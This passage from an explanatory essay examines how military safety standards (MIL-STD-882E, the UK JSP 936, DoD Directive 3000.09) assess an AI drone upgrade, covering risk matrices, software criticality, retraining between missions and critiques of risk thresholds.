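| All collisions | 0.045 | 0.041 |

The new version fails to avoid aircraft 60% less often but reduces collisions by only 9%. If one needless turn in 1,500 caused a collision, the new version would be more dangerous than the old one. An assessor therefore needs good data on needless turns, although the supplier will probably advertise the 60% reduction.

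### From hazard to risk level

The procedure starts with a list of hazards. Engineers examine the hardware, the software, the users and the environment, and they study accidents with similar systems. They enter each hazard in a tracking system that both the government and the contractor can read. The drone has at least two hazards: failing to avoid an aircraft and turning needlessly. The second is easy to overlook because the pilot used to prevent most needless turns.

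Next, the engineers assign a severity to each hazard. A collision with a light aircraft can kill, so both hazards are Catastrophic. If the drone only hit a pylon and caused a $500,000 loss, the mishap would be Marginal, the third of the four classes.

The engineers then choose a probability level. Over 20 years, the fleet can expect 0.32 collisions from misses and 0.5 from needless turns. Both fit the level called Remote, which for a fleet means "unlikely, but can reasonably be expected to occur". Severity and probability together give the risk level:

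| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Both hazards are Serious, as they were with the old version at 0.8 and 0.1 collisions in 20 years, so the matrix shows no difference between the versions. It helps officials decide which risks need attention, but it's too coarse to show whether an upgrade is worthwhile.

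The result also depends on whether risk is measured per mission or over the fleet's life. The chance of a collision from a needless turn is 25 in a million per mission, but 39% over the fleet's 20 years. The Department of Defense generally considers Improbable to mean less than one in a million, and it requires each programme to document its numerical definitions. Programmes can also make a risk look smaller by splitting it into several hazards. If this programme listed needless turns for birds, clouds and glare separately, each would seem rarer than needless turns as a whole.

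### Reducing the risk

The Department of Defense lists five kinds of safety measure, from most to least effective. The examples are for the drone.

1. **Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design.** A satellite could photograph the bridge.
2. **Change the design to reduce the risk.** A lighter drone would do less damage in a collision.
3. **Add engineered features or devices.** A run-time assurance layer could block any turn towards another aircraft.
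4. **Add warning devices.** An alarm could alert the remote pilot.
5. **Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.** Pilots could practise taking over.

For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on the last kind alone. In the vigilance experiments, too, warnings alone were not enough. A safety layer ranks above the pilot's attention for the same reason. If the layer prevented four out of five collisions caused by needless turns, the new version would cause 0.021 collisions a year, less than half as many as the old one.

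Engineers must then verify that each measure is in place and works. Next, before anyone is exposed to the residual risk, the proper authority decides whether to accept it. Serious and High risks also need the formal agreement of a representative of the users, but nobody in this process represents the people in the light aircraft.

The standard sets no maximum number of deaths. It defines acceptable risk as whatever the authority is willing to accept without further measures, which can include a High risk. Programmes may use their own matrix if their service formally approves it. In a U.S. Air Force supplement for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, risks that the standard rates Serious are Medium. A group or division commander there can accept them without consulting anyone outside the centre. There may be good local reasons for this, but a reader who sees "Medium"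 in a safety report needs to know which matrix the engineers used.

The current edition of the U.S. military's system safety standard is still MIL-STD-882E with the September 2023 change on civilian harm (U.S. Air Force, *Standard Practice System Safety*, 2023), according to a standards catalogue in June 2026. Green pointed out in a 2023 conference presentation that MIL-STD-882E had no guidance on machine learning. DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend a revised edition, 882F, or replacement by a civilian standard. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard, because the military one has little detail on which measures suit which level of risk.

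### Why more autonomy requires more proof

The matrix doesn't work well for software. The Department of Defense considers it "difficult at best" to determine how likely a single software function is to fail, and rules out estimates from historical data. Assessors therefore look at how severe a failure could be and how much control the software has. Together these give a criticality index from 1 to 5, and software rated 1 requires the most work.

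| Control category | What the software does | Index if Catastrophic | Index if Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, and nothing can reliably intervene in time | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Gives commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 |
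| 4. Influential | Informs the operator, who doesn't have to act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls anything dangerous nor gives safety information | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires neither analysis nor safety tests.

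If the drone's pilot had to confirm each turn and had independent alarms, the old software was in category 3, with an index of 2. The new software turns the drone too quickly for anyone to intervene, so it is in category 1, with an index of 1. The programme has to do more work to prove that the new software is safe, even though it probably fails less often. This rule is reasonable because the pilot had a chance to catch a fault in the old software before it caused an accident, but a fault in the new software can cause one directly.

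The extra work is hard to do for a neural network because its behaviour depends on millions of learned values, while its code may be just a short program that multiplies numbers. Engineers could check every line of the drone's code and still not know why it turns for clouds. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the British rules for military AI, acknowledges that engineers often can't trace detailed requirements through a learned model.

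If the work for index 1 is incomplete, the American programme must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask the authority to accept a High risk. An upgrade that reduces collisions can therefore be rated worse than the software it replaces.

A safety layer that has time to intervene moves the new software to category 2, but the index for a Catastrophic hazard is still 1. The index changes to 2, a less critical level, only if another person or device has to complete the command and there are several independent safeguards. The safety layer also needs a full analysis, which is much easier because the layer is simple.

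A programme could claim a lower category for targeting software because an officer checks each recommendation, but if the officer has 20 seconds per target, as in the accounts from Gaza, the check is hardly an independent safeguard.

### Accepting, restricting or rejecting the upgrade

Testers should first establish that the new version misses fewer aircraft. They could stage 150 encounters and pass the software if it fails no more than eight times. A version that fails in 10% of encounters, as the old one does, would have a 3% chance of passing, while one that fails in 4% would have an 85% chance. The encounters should include gliders, balloons and other aircraft that were missing from the training data, and testers should report the results for each kind separately.

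For full acceptance, the owners would also need:

- records from ordinary flights that show how often the drone turns needlessly and how close those turns bring it to other aircraft
- a safety layer that engineers have analysed and tested on its own
- a plan for use under which total harm falls, even if the fleet flies more missions
- a way to detect in service that the failure rate is higher than expected.

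Restricting the software's use makes sense when the evidence is good for some conditions and poor for others. If the software passes the staged encounters but nobody knows how dangerous the needless turns are, the owners could allow automatic turns over the sea and require the pilot's confirmation near an airport. They could then collect the missing data at low risk, though only for flights over the sea.

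They should reject the upgrade if it misses more aircraft of any type that carries people, unless they can keep the drone away from such aircraft. They should also reject it if the needless turns, realistically estimated, cancel the gain, or if the software can override the safety layer. But rejection leaves the old version in service, with its 0.045 collisions a year. If that is too many, the owners may have to restrict the old version as well.

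### The British rules

British safety practice requires people to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a second camera for the drones costs £200,000 and prevents 0.2 collisions over 20 years, each of which would kill two people. That is £500,000 for each death prevented, which the owners would struggle to call grossly disproportionate. An American authority could accept the risk without the camera if it considered the risk low enough. But the US Department of Defense also asks programmes to reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, so the difference is smaller in practice.

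JSP 936 contains no general ALARP rule, although people often associate the two. It applies similar wording to the ways an enemy could attack a model, and refers other safety questions to an older defence standard, Def Stan 00-056. Its own contribution is mostly about evidence. Confidence in a system must match how much people rely on it, and officials should record why they chose AI with major risks over existing technology. If a system is too difficult to check, "AI must not be adopted".

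The UK Ministry of Defence is unusually explicit about untested conditions. It doesn't expect AI to be reliable outside its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to work in) or free of errors inside it, but developers must show that the system behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the domain. They must also define its response to those inputs they can reasonably expect, and consider whether it should "fail safe" or "fail operational". A reconnaissance drone that loses its navigation can fail safe by landing in an empty field. An air-defence battery under attack may have to fail operational, meaning it keeps working, because shutting down would expose the people it protects. Users must monitor whether conditions have moved outside the tested domain.

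The Ministry of Defence allows developers to argue that a new system is no riskier than the one it replaces. The upgraded drone would pass this test, with 0.041 collisions a year against 0.045 before the upgrade. But collisions from needless turns have increased fivefold, and these may endanger different people, because pilots who used to fly safely beside the drone's route now face more of the risk. A fair comparison should therefore include the risk to each group as well as the total.

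The ministry issued these rules in November 2024, when its detailed guidance on ethical risk assessment was still to come in a second part.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The unarmed drone falls under MIL-STD-882E, but a drone that selects and attacks targets must also comply with the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version added a flowchart of approval decisions and a working group, but no major new limits.

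One purpose of the directive is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. In a summary of the 2012 version, the Federation of American Scientists quotes its causes of failure, which include jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Developers therefore can't dismiss a failure only because nobody had foreseen the conditions. The summary also quotes the definition of an "unintended engagement", which covers attacks on people or objects that the operators didn't mean to target. The definition includes harm to civilians beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a commander lawfully permits more civilian deaths, fewer attacks count as unintended, even though the weapon is no more accurate.

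On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update this directive and ordered yearly reviews, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline was 3 September, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

The memorandum's aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The senator warned against shorter testing and weaker safeguards. In a letter to the department, Gallego (2026) also asked how it would prevent adversaries from manipulating weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. This is hard to test for, because an enemy will look for conditions the testers left out.

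CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, even if a separate drone drops the bomb. Otherwise the drone could face stricter review than the software that chose its target.

### Civil aviation guidance

The European Defence Agency lists two civil aviation efforts among those relevant to defence. One is from the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA has no authority over military aircraft, but military certifiers can borrow its methods. In its 2024 guidance, which covers models that stop learning before approval, EASA asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the conditions for which they have demonstrated performance, and to tell users when inputs fall outside those conditions. In the other effort, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been writing ED-324/ARP6983, a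 process standard for developing and certifying aviation systems that contain machine learning.

A military drone would need further tests even if it met every civil requirement. The UK Ministry of Defence calls the gap between civil and military conditions the "military delta". For a commercial drone used by the military, this gap would include jamming, smoke and gunfire.

### Models that change between missions

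Approval applies to a particular version of a system. The U.S. Air Force supplement, for example, requires engineers to assess and accept the risk again whenever someone modifies the system. This is manageable with yearly updates, but not when a fighter's detector needs retraining overnight to find camouflaged missile batteries.

The European Defence Agency's experts propose incremental qualification for such cases. They would base it on the trade-off between mission and safety, which they want approval authorities to help define. The hard part is deciding which tests engineers can safely leave out.

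The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, because retraining can make a model lose abilities it had. The old behaviour is easier to check. If the engineers have 3,000 archived pictures of uncamouflaged batteries and the new model finds them all, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.1% of batteries like those. But they may have only 30 pictures of batteries under the new camouflage, which the model was retrained to recognise. If it finds all 30, they can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 10% of such batteries.

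Repeated updates create two more problems. If engineers use the same archive to choose between models every night, they gradually select models that suit the archive, and the test results overstate how well those models perform. A separate team should therefore hold back some pictures and add new ones. Small losses also accumulate. If each update is allowed to raise the miss rate by 5%, the rate can be 2.7 times as high after 20 updates. Engineers can prevent this by comparing every version with the first approved one, much as American programmes keep the first risk assessment of a hazard as a fixed baseline.

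The Ministry of Defence also requires engineers to show that performance remains satisfactory after a substantial change to the processor or operating system. A change of processor can affect the outcome, as when an AlphaDogfight agent won on one graphics processor and lost on another.

The fighter's crew could also use both models at once. The old detector would still report the batteries it recognises, and the new one would add the camouflaged ones. Retraining then couldn't cause the aircraft to miss a battery that the old detector would have found, though the crew would get more false alarms. For a crew that only wants to avoid missiles, a false alarm may mean a short detour. If the same detector chooses targets for bombs, a false alarm could lead to an attack on a barn, so the update would need much stronger evidence.

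Nightly approvals could also become a formality. An official who has approved 50 updates without incident may stop reading the test results, just as a pilot may stop checking reliable software. It would be better to agree in advance which changes engineers may make, which tests each version must pass and which results would ground it.

### The dispute over risk thresholds

These procedures can work only if the tests are relevant and someone has set a reasonable limit on risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that military AI often meets neither condition.

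Khlaaf and Myers West first criticise developers for using general tests to support claims about particular military uses. Aviation authorities approve a specific aircraft for specific conditions, whereas AI companies report how well a model solves puzzles or resists harmful requests. Neither result shows that the model can find a missile launcher in smoke. They cite an Israeli program that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data. It reportedly made no allowance for phones switched off or for children who had none. A general test would not have revealed this mistake.

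They also warn that errors accumulate when one AI system uses another's output. If software transcribes a call, translates it and then identifies the speaker as a fighter, and each step is right 90% of the time independently of the others, all three steps are right only about 73% of the time.

The second criticism is that AI companies now both calculate the risks and decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West, who make this criticism, also believe the companies use fear of a race with China to justify lower standards. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who had worked on the atomic bomb and who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy engineers should calculate the risks and society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast the AI companies' standards with the safety integrity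 levels used in other industries. The strictest level allows a safety function to fail in at most 0.01% of the cases where it has to act, and the loosest in up to 10%. The upgraded drone, with its 4% failure rate, would meet only the loosest level.

The AI Now Institute, where both researchers work, goes further and sees a strong case for a moratorium on military AI until developers can provide sufficient proof of safety. It notes that the evidence about systems such as Lavender is not public.

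The argument about limits is weaker than the one about tests. Khlaaf and Myers West say that MIL-STD-882E defines thresholds for acceptable risk, but the standard leaves the final decision to an official and allows local risk matrices, so American defence had no fixed limit for AI companies to lower. Their claim that neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data is too strong, since image models often lose some accuracy on unfamiliar pictures without failing completely. They also reject human performance as a benchmark because machines fail in different ways. That is a good reason to examine the kinds of failure as well as their number, but someone choosing between a drone and a helicopter crew still needs to compare the two.

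The main reply to their criticism is that armed forces have to weigh risk against operational need. Limits for nuclear power are meant for a country at peace, where people can wait for a safer design. In war, waiting also causes deaths, and soldiers routinely accept risks that no power company could impose. Both sets of rules allow for this. Under the American standard, the aim is acceptable risk within the constraints of operational effectiveness. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that ethical risks may require trade-offs with military requirements, provided that a responsible senior officer identifies and manages them.

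This reply justifies a higher limit in some cases, but not poor tests. A commander with troops under fire may reasonably use a drone that fails in 4% of encounters. But the commander can't make that decision properly if the supplier has tested the drone only in clear weather and the true figure is 20%. If there is no time for a full test, the commander should at least know that the failure rate is a guess. The need also has to be real for the particular mission, and urgency is a poor reason to skip a check on a target that has stood in the same place for ten years.
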